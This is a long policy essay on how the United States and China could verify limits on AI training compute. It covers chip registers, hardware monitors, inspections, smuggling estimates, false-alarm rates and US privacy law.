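A complete halt is the easiest rule to verify, because a data centre that is off draws almost no power and gives off almost no heat. It is also by far the most expensive rule to obey. David (in Somerville) (2026), a LessWrong contributor who doesn't claim to be an expert, reviewed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. He writes that the technical tools are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres start up again.

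A large project needs engineers, managers and technicians who know what it is for, and they can reveal information that inspectors could not get by counting chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one route to verification, because it would let employees confirm or contradict their employer's claims. Inspectors could also interview staff.

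Both methods depend on what happens to employees who talk. People who expose secret state projects risk prison in both China and the United States. A treaty could offer them asylum, but it could hardly protect the relatives they leave behind. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists abroad and to take their families out with them. Iraq was under threat of invasion, so this is weak evidence of what a great power would accept. Employees might also tell foreign interviewers trade secrets unrelated to the treaty.

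### Equipment on or near the chips

Technical methods are less mature. The simplest is a location check, in which a server in a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The check reveals little besides the chip's rough position. But anyone who extracts the key can use it to sign replies from somewhere else.

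A sensor outside an AI chip can give some idea of what the chip is doing. In Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a coil recorded the current flowing to a GPU. Kimpson taught a program to recognise the current when the chip was idle or running inference, and to raise an alarm at anything else. He then tried to hide training in five ways. When he alternated it with permitted work, one of the five, the program caught all 188 attempts, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

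This is a strong result for such a cheap instrument, but the method has to work on far more chips. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor with that rate of false alarms, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour and would have to combine the signals somehow. Kimpson also found that the operator can defeat the method by secretly training a model while the inspectors record what permitted work looks like. The program then treats training as normal and raises no alarm.

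Inspectors could learn more from a sample of the work itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligent AI, describes a way to do this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Devices on the network cables record the data going in and out of the chips, and the operator declares what program produced it. A separate computer then repeats part of the work to check whether the results match. The equipment is meant to be quick to add to existing data centres.

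Inspectors would need to repeat only a small sample of the recorded jobs. If 1% of the jobs are not what the operator says they are, and inspectors repeat 500 chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. An operator who wanted to cheat would therefore try to keep forbidden work out of the recordings, so inspectors would also have to make sure that no unmonitored cable is connected to the chips.

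To repeat the work, the second computer needs the model's parameters, which are worth billions of dollars. The Oxford report proposes using a data centre that both sides have examined and trust, with simple hardware built only for this purpose. It would take in the secret files and release only the verdict. The report estimates that within a few years states could verify what happens in data centres. Alexander is more optimistic in *Introducing Plan A*, estimating that the equipment for Plan A is one to two years away. He discloses that he has recommended grants to organisations developing it.

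Companies and researchers have begun to build some of this. Amodo, which makes verification hardware, describes a pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* and calls for an independent team to attack such systems and publish the results, including the failures. Nobody has yet built the shared data centre, and IFP still lists a fully verifiable one among the projects the US government and industry should build together.

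Cryptography may eventually make the trusted computer unnecessary. In November 2026 Anthropic and its partners released FlashProve, a program that can prove a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's parameters. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as generating the reply normally. An operator could prove one reply in a thousand, which would add about 7% to the computing work. But FlashProve applies only to inference, and a valid proof for one reply doesn't show what the other chips in the building were doing.

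| Method | What it shows | What it gives away | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites, power and trade records, spying | Large sites and their rough capacity | Nothing that the other side has to hand over | In use |
| Inspectors who count chips | Whether the declared chips are there | Location, layout and size of sites | Possible now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans and secret projects | Anything the staff know | Possible now, with weak protection for staff |
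| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Very little | Technically simple, if the chip's key is safe |
| Current sensors | Whether work looks like what the operator declared | Patterns of use | Tested in a laboratory |
| Network recorders and repeated work | Whether a sample matches the declaration | Parameters and data, unless a trusted site repeats the work | Designs and pilots |
| Cryptographic proofs | Which model gave a certain reply | Almost nothing | Prototype, too expensive for every reply |

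A treaty could combine these methods so that a state would have to defeat several at once to cheat. One scheme has six largely independent layers. Three use hardware, either security features in the chips or separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the six together would have a 98% chance. That is the best case, because a state that planned to cheat would prepare for all six, and a single well-guarded secret site might escape most of them.

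### A ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP

MIRI's draft agreement, which seeks to halt development until someone can build superintelligence safely, sets very low limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Owners would have to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so an unregistered cluster could not break the limit quickly by itself. At $40,000 each, 16 chips cost about $640,000, so the register would include many universities and medium-sized companies. The ban would allow a model like AlphaFold 2, which used less than a tenth of the permitted computing, but it would rule out Grok-3, which used more than 100 times the limit, and every leading model since.

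A limit this low is hard to police at a large site. With all its chips on one job, New Carlisle would pass 10^24 operations in about an hour, so monthly or even daily visits could not enforce the ban. Inspectors would need permanent equipment that checks what the chips compute, and the campus would have to stay switched off until it was installed.

The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Without this rule, better algorithms would let developers do more and more with 10^24 operations. But research is far harder to see than chips, because a researcher can work out a new training method on a whiteboard. MIRI concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but it thinks a race to superintelligence would be worse.

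### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes Plan A, which would let AI development continue under joint supervision. It presents the plan as a story about the years to 2040, but the group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, stresses that the plan is a recommendation and not a forecast. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research.

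The two governments first order chip makers to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends auditors to the other's factories. They then trace existing chips through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Each country still regulates its own companies. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. They estimate that the verification hardware would initially cost under $10 billion and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

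According to Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, the plan's verification supplement recommends first checking that chips are running only approved models, and adding checks on training later. This order makes technical sense because inspectors with a list of approved models can regenerate a sample of replies, while training is harder to check. But until inspectors can check training, companies can't legally train new models. Lui therefore warns against putting most of the field's money and political effort into inference checks, and thinks some of it should go into methods that would allow limited training to continue.

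From the early 2030s, the two countries would let companies train stronger models, up to a shared limit on capabilities that the countries would raise together. All AI research would be public. This would remove much of the conflict between verification and secrecy, because a Chinese inspector would learn little from training code that an American company had already published. Customers' data and military work would still need protection.

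Finally, each side could immediately stop the chips in the other's data centres, which is meant to ensure that neither gains by breaking the deal. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

The plan's team has modelled the kind of secret project that it gives about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040. In one scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. That is about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading developers had before the deal. The team also expects the project to struggle to use the best legal models for its research, because inspectors would be checking what those models do.

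At 40% utilisation, those 500,000 chips would still pass MIRI's limit in under an hour and a half. They are tolerable under Plan A only because the legal projects would be much larger and the hidden one would have a long way to go. The 10% is also a rough figure. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

The team gives the deal only about an even chance of reaching 2040 without dissolving or badly degrading. Alexander compares it with arms control. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it.

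### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Several readers of Plan A thought that no version of the deal could satisfy both countries, because China might accept equality with the United States but would never sign a treaty that fixed it in second place, and the United States would insist on staying ahead. American policy gives this view some support. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the official aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It also reports that China is telling users to remove Anthropic's models, which it accuses of enabling American surveillance, and that the United States is moving towards barring Chinese models from government and companies.

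Alexander replies that China is losing the race, so a tie that both sides can enforce would be better for China than the likely alternative. He also thinks Chinese leaders share the fear of moving too fast. This is a reasonable account of China's interests, but China's weaker position makes the American problem worse, because the further ahead the United States is, the more it gives up by accepting a tie.

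Plan A sets the same ceiling on models' abilities for the United States and China. But about 72% of all AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so American companies could run several times as many copies of an equally capable model. China could object that this leaves it in second place, while American politicians could object that they had given up their lead in the models themselves. The plan allows some rebalancing, for instance in each country's share of robots, which gives negotiators something to trade but also more to argue about.

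A deal would also need a procedure for making decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal*, the LessWrong critique quoted earlier, says that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see all computing but contains no decision procedures. If the American side thought a new model was safe and the Chinese side did not, better monitoring would not resolve the disagreement. The critique calls the plan half a deal, which seems fair. The nuclear and chemical treaties define violations more clearly, but their members still struggle to agree on how to respond to them.

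Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale about world leaders setting politics aside. The plan's defenders answer that deals often look impossible until a crisis, and point to the trillions of dollars that governments paid out during Covid. Covid fits that pattern, but a crisis can also end cooperation, as when China suspended its help on fentanyl for 15 months over Taiwan.

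A better precedent is China's agreement in August 2022, three weeks after it stopped cooperating on drugs, to let American inspectors examine the working papers of accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. It had refused for more than a decade on grounds of national security, but Congress had threatened to remove some 200 Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. By December the American audit regulator said it had full access for the first time. China will evidently let American officials read private companies' files if it has enough to lose, and American chips might provide similar leverage while China still needs them. China's securities regulator described the agreement as reciprocal, with each side allowed to inspect and investigate the relevant accounting firms in the other's territory. However, audit papers are much less sensitive than a leading developer's models and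 code.

Official talks have been much more modest. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which the editor of the newsletter Sinocism wrote with an AI model, suggests permanent talks on a short list of shared dangers, though he doubts that politics will allow them.

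By September 2026, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. An alert system requires a way to communicate and some goodwill, but no inspection. Plan A, by contrast, begins with joint control of chips.

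Researchers have gone further than their governments. In November, 12 authors from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss how the two countries could turn a promise about AI into a specific claim that each can check, and develop equipment that both trust. Arms control scientists did similar work long before governments used it. The paper does not bind either government, and the researchers say practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

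### Which demands would be new

Rivals have already accepted some of the access that an AI agreement would need. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Posting auditors at the chipmakers TSMC or SMIC would be very similar. The last START treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and the host could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing the design. But China was not a party to either treaty, and both concerned weapons that the governments themselves owned.

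Nuclear inspectors have no compulsory powers in the United States or China, so a treaty that made both countries open their data centres would go beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, since its inspectors visit private plants in both countries on equal terms. But they visit an average plant only about once every 25 years, while an AI inspectorate would have to monitor large data centres all the time.

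None of these treaties sets a precedent for continuously checking what private companies compute. Nuclear inspectors keep cameras running in plants, but only to record containers of material. A data centre does many kinds of work at once, from drug design to writing emails, and some of it belongs to armies and intelligence agencies. Even a device that gives only a yes or no answer would be installed alongside all this work, and each side would suspect the other of hiding something in the device.

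MIRI's restrictions on research would be new as well. Arms control treaties limit tests, weapons and materials, and the chemical weapons treaty forbids developing weapons, but no inspectorate tries to find out what ideas civilian scientists are working on. Plan A avoids such a ban by making research public. Companies would then have to publish methods they now guard as their main commercial advantage, and no arms control treaty has required that either.

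The most far-reaching proposal would let each country halt the other's data centres. In the version where American data centres move to Mongolia and need regular messages from China to keep working, the United States would let a rival stop a large part of its economy at will, and China would accept the same risk. Nuclear deterrence also rests on each side's ability to harm the other, but neither government had to make its own industry depend on the other's permission. A power to inspect and complain would be much easier to accept, and it would leave each country free to decide how to respond if it caught the other cheating.

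## What a monitoring system would miss

A government can respond only to the cheating it detects, and it will not detect all of it. Bank reporting has lasted more than fifty years, although the authorities intercept only a tiny share of criminal money. Controls on drug-making chemicals also remain in place, although most of the chemicals that illegal drug makers use are not on the treaty's lists. Governments keep both systems because each arrest and seized shipment is worth something, even if much else gets through. Whether a similar miss rate would be acceptable in a compute monitoring system depends on the system's purpose.

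Missing data matters least when the purpose of monitoring is to gather statistics. Officials can learn how fast computing power is growing from a sample, as long as it stays typical of the whole. Epoch AI estimates that its public map of data centres covered 46% of working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Despite the gaps, the map shows where many of the largest sites are and how quickly they grow.

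A safety rule, such as a duty to report a large model before release, needs better coverage, but it would probably still work if monitoring missed one training run in ten. A company has to announce a model to sell it, so the regulator would eventually hear about most of the missed runs and could penalise the developer. The regulator might never hear about a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

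A ban on large runs has to catch nearly all of them. A percentage is also a poor measure of how well a ban works, because violators don't pick their chips at random. If inspectors can account for 98.5% of the world's chips, as Plan A predicts, a secret project will use the other 1.5%.

### What 1.5% of the world's chips could do

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The stock has grown since, so an example based on that figure understates what the same share would be today. If 1.5% of the 20 million were untracked, that would be 300,000. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier:

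300,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^20) = about 830,000 seconds, or 9.6 days

The table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column uses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the unofficial estimate for the largest models of 2026.

| Untracked share | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 600,000 | 5 days | 2 months |
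| 1.5% | 300,000 | 10 days | 4 months |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 5 months | 5 years |
| 0.04% | 8,000 | 1 year | 13 years |

To be sure that nobody could secretly complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.96% of all chips. No system described so far comes near that for anything people can buy and sell. Preventing a secret project from matching the largest models of 2026 within a year would be easier, but inspectors would still have to account for about 99.5% of chips.

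These times apply only if one project controls all the missing chips and can power them. At the earlier estimate of 42 megawatts for 30,000 H100s, a site with 300,000 would draw about 420 megawatts, roughly half as much as San Diego, and a satellite would probably detect it. The missing chips are also likely to belong to many unconnected owners. The table therefore gives the worst case, which is the relevant one for a ban but much too pessimistic for a safety rule.

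The same percentage will mean more computing power every year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity of all chips sold so far grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports that data centres should hold about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. At that point, 1.5% of them would be 3 million chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in less than a day even if each were no faster than an H100.

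Inspectors would also have trouble measuring the missing share. Chips take time to install, and Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months between sale and operation. On that assumption, some 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were not yet running at the end of 2025, 13 times as many as in the 1.5% example. They were in warehouses, on ships or in half-finished buildings. An inspector who only compared sales with working chips could not tell a stolen chip from a late one. An inspector with a register that tracked each serial number could, but only if every owner reported the transfer.

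### Danger without much compute

Even if a regulator could count every operation, the count would only roughly indicate how dangerous a model is. A model that helps with weapons may take far less computation to train than a harmless one. Biden's order partly allowed for this by setting a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

Better algorithms make any fixed threshold less useful. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites estimates from 2023 and 2024 that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^24. The example run on 30,000 H100s would need only about 1,100 of them for the same 96 days. To keep track of that ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold 27-fold, and many more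 lawful projects would have to report.

A developer can also use distillation, which means collecting answers from someone else's strong model and training its own model to imitate them. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said in spring 2026 that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of doing this through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A distilled model's FLOP total leaves out the compute that went into the model it imitates, so the total may understate the new model's capability.

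Models with published parameters create a similar problem. Seferis and Fist note that other researchers have removed the safety training from such a model easily and cheaply. No compute threshold would catch this, and even a threshold set low enough to attempt it would also cover hobbyists.

The peak speed of chips is also a poor guide to how many copies of a finished model they can run. Epoch AI has a separate index for this, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A government worried about millions of AI agents working at once would underestimate the growth in this capacity if it looked only at H100-equivalents.

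Compute remains useful as a first filter because leading developers still use enormous amounts of it, and a regulator can measure it before there is a model to test for safety. A report of 10^26 FLOP is a reason to ask what the model can do, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may still be unsafe.

### The same chips do both jobs

Companies use the same chips, and increasingly the same 8-bit number formats, for training and inference, so a declared data centre full of chatbot traffic could also be used for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which 1% of OpenAI's chips could repeat in about five weeks at 40% utilisation. OpenAI would not need to hide any hardware to do this, so an inspector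 would have to notice a small change in what some of its chips were doing.

Reinforcement learning makes the change harder to notice. The model attempts many tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, although its purpose is training, so someone classifying a company's computing jobs as training or inference could easily misclassify much of this work.

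This matters most for an agreement that allows inference and forbids training, which is how Plan A's verification would start. The agreement would have to specify whether a model may generate millions of practice answers if nobody has yet used them to change its parameters. The solution is simpler for a reporting law, which can require developers to count those answers towards the total.

### Owners with no one to contradict them

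When a developer trains on its own chips, no cloud company can contradict what it reports, and Google is the hardest such case. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, uses slightly under half of the company's computing power, with the rest going to other Google services and outside customers, but only Google knows the exact division.

Google also designs its own AI chips, so a regulator can't count them by asking Nvidia. It could ask Broadcom, which supplies the chips and shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom's records would show how much computing power Google received, and therefore the most it could have used for training, but not what Google used it for.

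American rules require every bank to have its compliance programme audited independently, and a similar requirement for data centres would be a partial remedy. An auditor with access to Google's job records could check the company's reports without passing the records to the government. But Google would pay the auditor, who would therefore have a reason not to investigate too closely.

### Chips that disappear on the way

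The United States has tried since 2022 to stop advanced chips from reaching China, which is a large test of how well a government can keep track of chips. It is imperfect because export control is not a register, and American officials get no help from China, where the missing chips end up. But the test involves real smugglers and a lot of money.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains how it arrived at its middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its researchers first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000. Two cases made up almost nine-tenths of that:

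- **Supermicro.** In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of this server maker and two associates with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. They allege that the group used dummy servers and false documents to deceive compliance auditors. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth to China, and the charges were unproven when Epoch AI wrote.
- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found only about 86,000. There may be an innocent explanation for the other 50,000, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

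The researchers then had to guess what share of smuggling is ever discovered. They chose a middle value of 25%, partly because the estimates they used put detection rates at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Their plausible range was 10% to 80%. After discounting doubtful allegations, this method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. A second method, based on the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals, gave about 700,000.

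The two methods agree fairly well, but the second also depends on guesses about sellers whom no reporter has met. CNAS, a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS, 2025). The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

The middle estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A predicts will go untraced. Plan A would have advantages that export officials lack, including China's cooperation and the sales records of every chip maker. But its inspectors would have to find chips that their owners have already spent years hiding.

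Some of the best evidence of smuggling came from comparing existing trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This is the same kind of check as a nuclear material balance, and anyone with both countries' trade statistics can do it.

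Factory records can show the right number of chips but the wrong customer. In October 2024, researchers found a part made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although the United States had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC had made nearly three million of these parts for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which passed them on to Huawei. A count of chips leaving TSMC would have included all of them but listed Sophgo as the customer.

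### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Counting chips would not reveal who rents them, because the hardware stays where the seller sent it. The committee cites reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was arranging to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. Even if a B200 were no faster than an H100, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in 80 days. The committee also cites a report that Alibaba trained its latest models in Southeast Asian data centres.

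American rules generally allowed this at the time. Since November 2026 it has required a licence above a fairly low limit, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing is involved. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates an upper bound of about 9 million H100-equivalents, the amount available for commercial rent out of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. That is nearly half the world's supply. Chinese customers must be renting far less, but outsiders can say little about how much less.

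ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that without customer checks or something similar, the US government cannot know how China uses American compute. This is true of rented chips, but that gap would be fairly easy to close, unlike the one left by smuggling, because the cloud company already has the customer's name and bill.

### Who can read the reports

Better reports help only if officials understand them. An official who overlooks the difference between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers can misjudge a run by a factor of two. Comparing an American export licence with a European declaration also requires converting units.

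There is more evidence of understaffing than of unskilled staff. The House committee calls American export enforcement "under-resourced" and says exporters have little incentive to check their customers properly, because the law caps civil penalties. Seferis and Fist recommend that government experts follow research on AI training continuously and revise the thresholds regularly. An agency could hire a few dozen such experts, but it would have to compete for them with the companies it regulates.

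### Training across many small sites

Thresholds for registering data centres are based on the assumption that a large training run needs a large site. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that developers could stay below current thresholds by spreading a run over many small sites, though the cost rises steeply with scale.

The study's main remedy is a register of chips. Spreading out a run wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips. A register that covers most of the world's chips makes it harder to collect those chips unnoticed. Rahman also proposes that owners register groups of chips with a lot of memory, even if their computing speed is below the limit. This rule would make evasion more expensive without affecting ordinary research workstations.

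Rahman also favours paying whistleblowers. A scattered project needs people to buy, install and repair equipment at every site, and any of them might talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial fraud between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Rahman suggests extending the rewards to people who report unauthorised training runs.

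Inspections at short notice would help because evidence from one site may lead inspectors to the others. Finally, investigators can use ordinary intelligence work, such as tracing payments and large purchases of equipment. They would have many chances to find a project while it lasted. If the chance of finding it were 5% each month, for example, the chance of finding it within two years would be about 70%.

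These remedies work better against companies than against governments. Rahman rates whistleblower rewards as highly effective against private projects but weak against a state, because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders in another country. A chip register and inspections are still moderately useful against states. According to the study, no single measure would stop a determined government, but together they would make a scattered project detectable again.

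The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz were less worried in Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They pointed out that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, however many buildings house that power, so a government can watch those companies' purchases. Rahman is concerned about developers who are determined to stay off any list of such companies. Both arguments support tracking who owns the chips as well as where the big buildings are. The article also warned that reinforcement learning might be easier to spread out than earlier training, though one researcher it quoted thought this highly uncertain.

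Customers might also split a job among several cloud companies. Seferis and Fist, in a paper for a 2026 AI conference, conclude that this could probably be detected, assuming that cloud companies verify customers' identities and share records of large jobs with one another or with a central office. The records could use code numbers in place of names. Such sharing looks harder politically than technically, because the office would need records from several countries. No government requires it today.

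### Too many alarms

Seferis and Fist would rather flag an innocent job than miss a forbidden one. This is reasonable if missing one could be disastrous, but when forbidden runs are rare, most of the flagged jobs may be innocent.

Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation they could complete about 20,000 jobs of 10^25 FLOP in a year. Suppose that lawful customers use a quarter of this capacity for 5,000 jobs of that size, including training, chatbot traffic and scientific simulations, and that five other runs are illicit. The regulator can set its alarm to be more or less sensitive. With invented but plausible error rates, the results might be:

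| Alarm setting | Illicit runs flagged | Lawful jobs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | 5 of 5 | 500 (10%) | 1% |
| Medium | 4 of 5 | 100 (2%) | 4% |
| Selective | 2 of 5 | 5 (0.1%) | 29% |

At the medium setting, 25 of every 26 alarms are false, even though the system correctly classifies about 98% of lawful jobs and 80% of illicit ones, because there are a thousand times as many lawful jobs as illicit ones. The sensitive setting flags every illicit run, but it also flags a hundred lawful jobs for each one. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would make this worse. If jobs of 10^24 FLOP were ten times as common, the medium setting would produce 1,000 false alarms a year.

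A regulator can tolerate 100 false alarms if an alarm leads only to questions. Suppose two officials need a week to compare a flagged job with the cloud bill and the customer's explanation. Checking the 100 false alarms and the four real cases would take 208 weeks of work, or about a year's work for five full-time officials. If their questions cleared 95 of the 100 innocent customers and none of the guilty ones, inspectors could visit all nine remaining customers.

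If each alarm instead shut down a data centre automatically, the same system would stop about two lawful projects a week, and governments would soon turn the alarm off or make it so selective that it missed most illicit runs. False alarms would also burden customers at any setting. At the medium setting, 100 innocent customers a year would have to explain their work to an official, and some would have to disclose records that they have good reasons to keep private.

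## Privacy, constitutional limits and misuse by governments

A customer whose computing job triggers an alert will have to show an official evidence, which might be a bill for chip-hours or the data used to train the model. Critics worry that customers' data could leak or reach a competitor, that the government could force cloud companies to comply with unconstitutional demands, and that a government could use the monitoring system for purposes unrelated to AI safety.

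Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. Encryption protects against leaks but does not stop a government from refusing to let a company train a model. Courts can strike down only unlawful demands, and much of what critics fear would be lawful.

### What could leak

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would do the checking, what they would collect and how they would keep it safe. They suggest that devices on the chips should record only limited information, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold or snapshots of the model's parameters, and never the training data. Recording whether a run has passed a threshold reveals very little, but parameters are a poor choice because they are the product itself, and a government archive of them would be worth stealing.

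Even usage figures have commercial value. A competitor who learned that a company had rented 50,000 chips for three months could guess the size and release date of its next model. Training data can also matter to people who have never heard of the developer, because it often contains identifiable or confidential information, particularly in health and finance (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*).

Confidential bank reports have leaked before. A FinCEN official passed some to a journalist at BuzzFeed News and went to prison for six months. In 2020, more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports became the basis of an international series of articles, which showed that large banks had kept moving money they suspected was dirty. The public had good reason to know this, but a suspicious activity report records only a bank's suspicion, and the customer may have done nothing wrong.

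### Why bank reporting is lawful

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, so the police usually need a warrant from a judge. Opponents of the Bank Secrecy Act used the amendment to challenge the act in court soon after it passed. According to the case summary on Justia, they argued that a bank keeping records on the Treasury's orders acts as a government agent and so "seizes" its customers' records. A lower court upheld the requirement to keep records but blocked the requirement to report domestic transactions.

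In *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules requiring banks to keep records of customers' transactions and to report large cash transactions to the government. The majority reasoned that keeping a record is not a search, since officials still need a subpoena or similar order to see it. It found the reports reasonable because they covered only large cash transactions and came from banks, which as companies have a weaker claim to privacy than people do. It did not decide whether customers could object to the reports, because none of the plaintiffs had shown that a report would cover them. Two of the six justices in the majority, whose votes were needed to uphold the rules, warned that a significant extension of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions.

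In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia had subpoenaed Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from his banks, which did not tell him. The Supreme Court held that he had no protected interest in these records, because he had given the information to the banks voluntarily and their employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. According to the summary published by Tax Notes, it made no difference that the Bank Secrecy Act required banks to keep such records. Under this principle, known as the third-party doctrine, someone who shares information with a company takes the risk that the company will pass it on.

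Under these two rulings, the government can order a company to keep records about its customers and then obtain the records without a warrant. Congress limited this power in 1978 with a law that generally requires federal agencies to notify customers, and let them object, before getting their bank records. But the law exempts the reports that banks must file under the Bank Secrecy Act, which are the closest model for reports on compute.

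### How phones changed the doctrine

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained, without a warrant, a week of records showing which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had used during a series of robberies. The government relied on *Miller*, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the police had needed a warrant. It reasoned that location records reveal far more about a person than cheques do, and that people can't really choose whether to share them because modern life is nearly impossible without a phone.

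The Supreme Court extended this in June in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police had made Google identify phones within 150 metres at the time. The data came from an optional feature that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search, even though the police received only two hours of it. They left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough.

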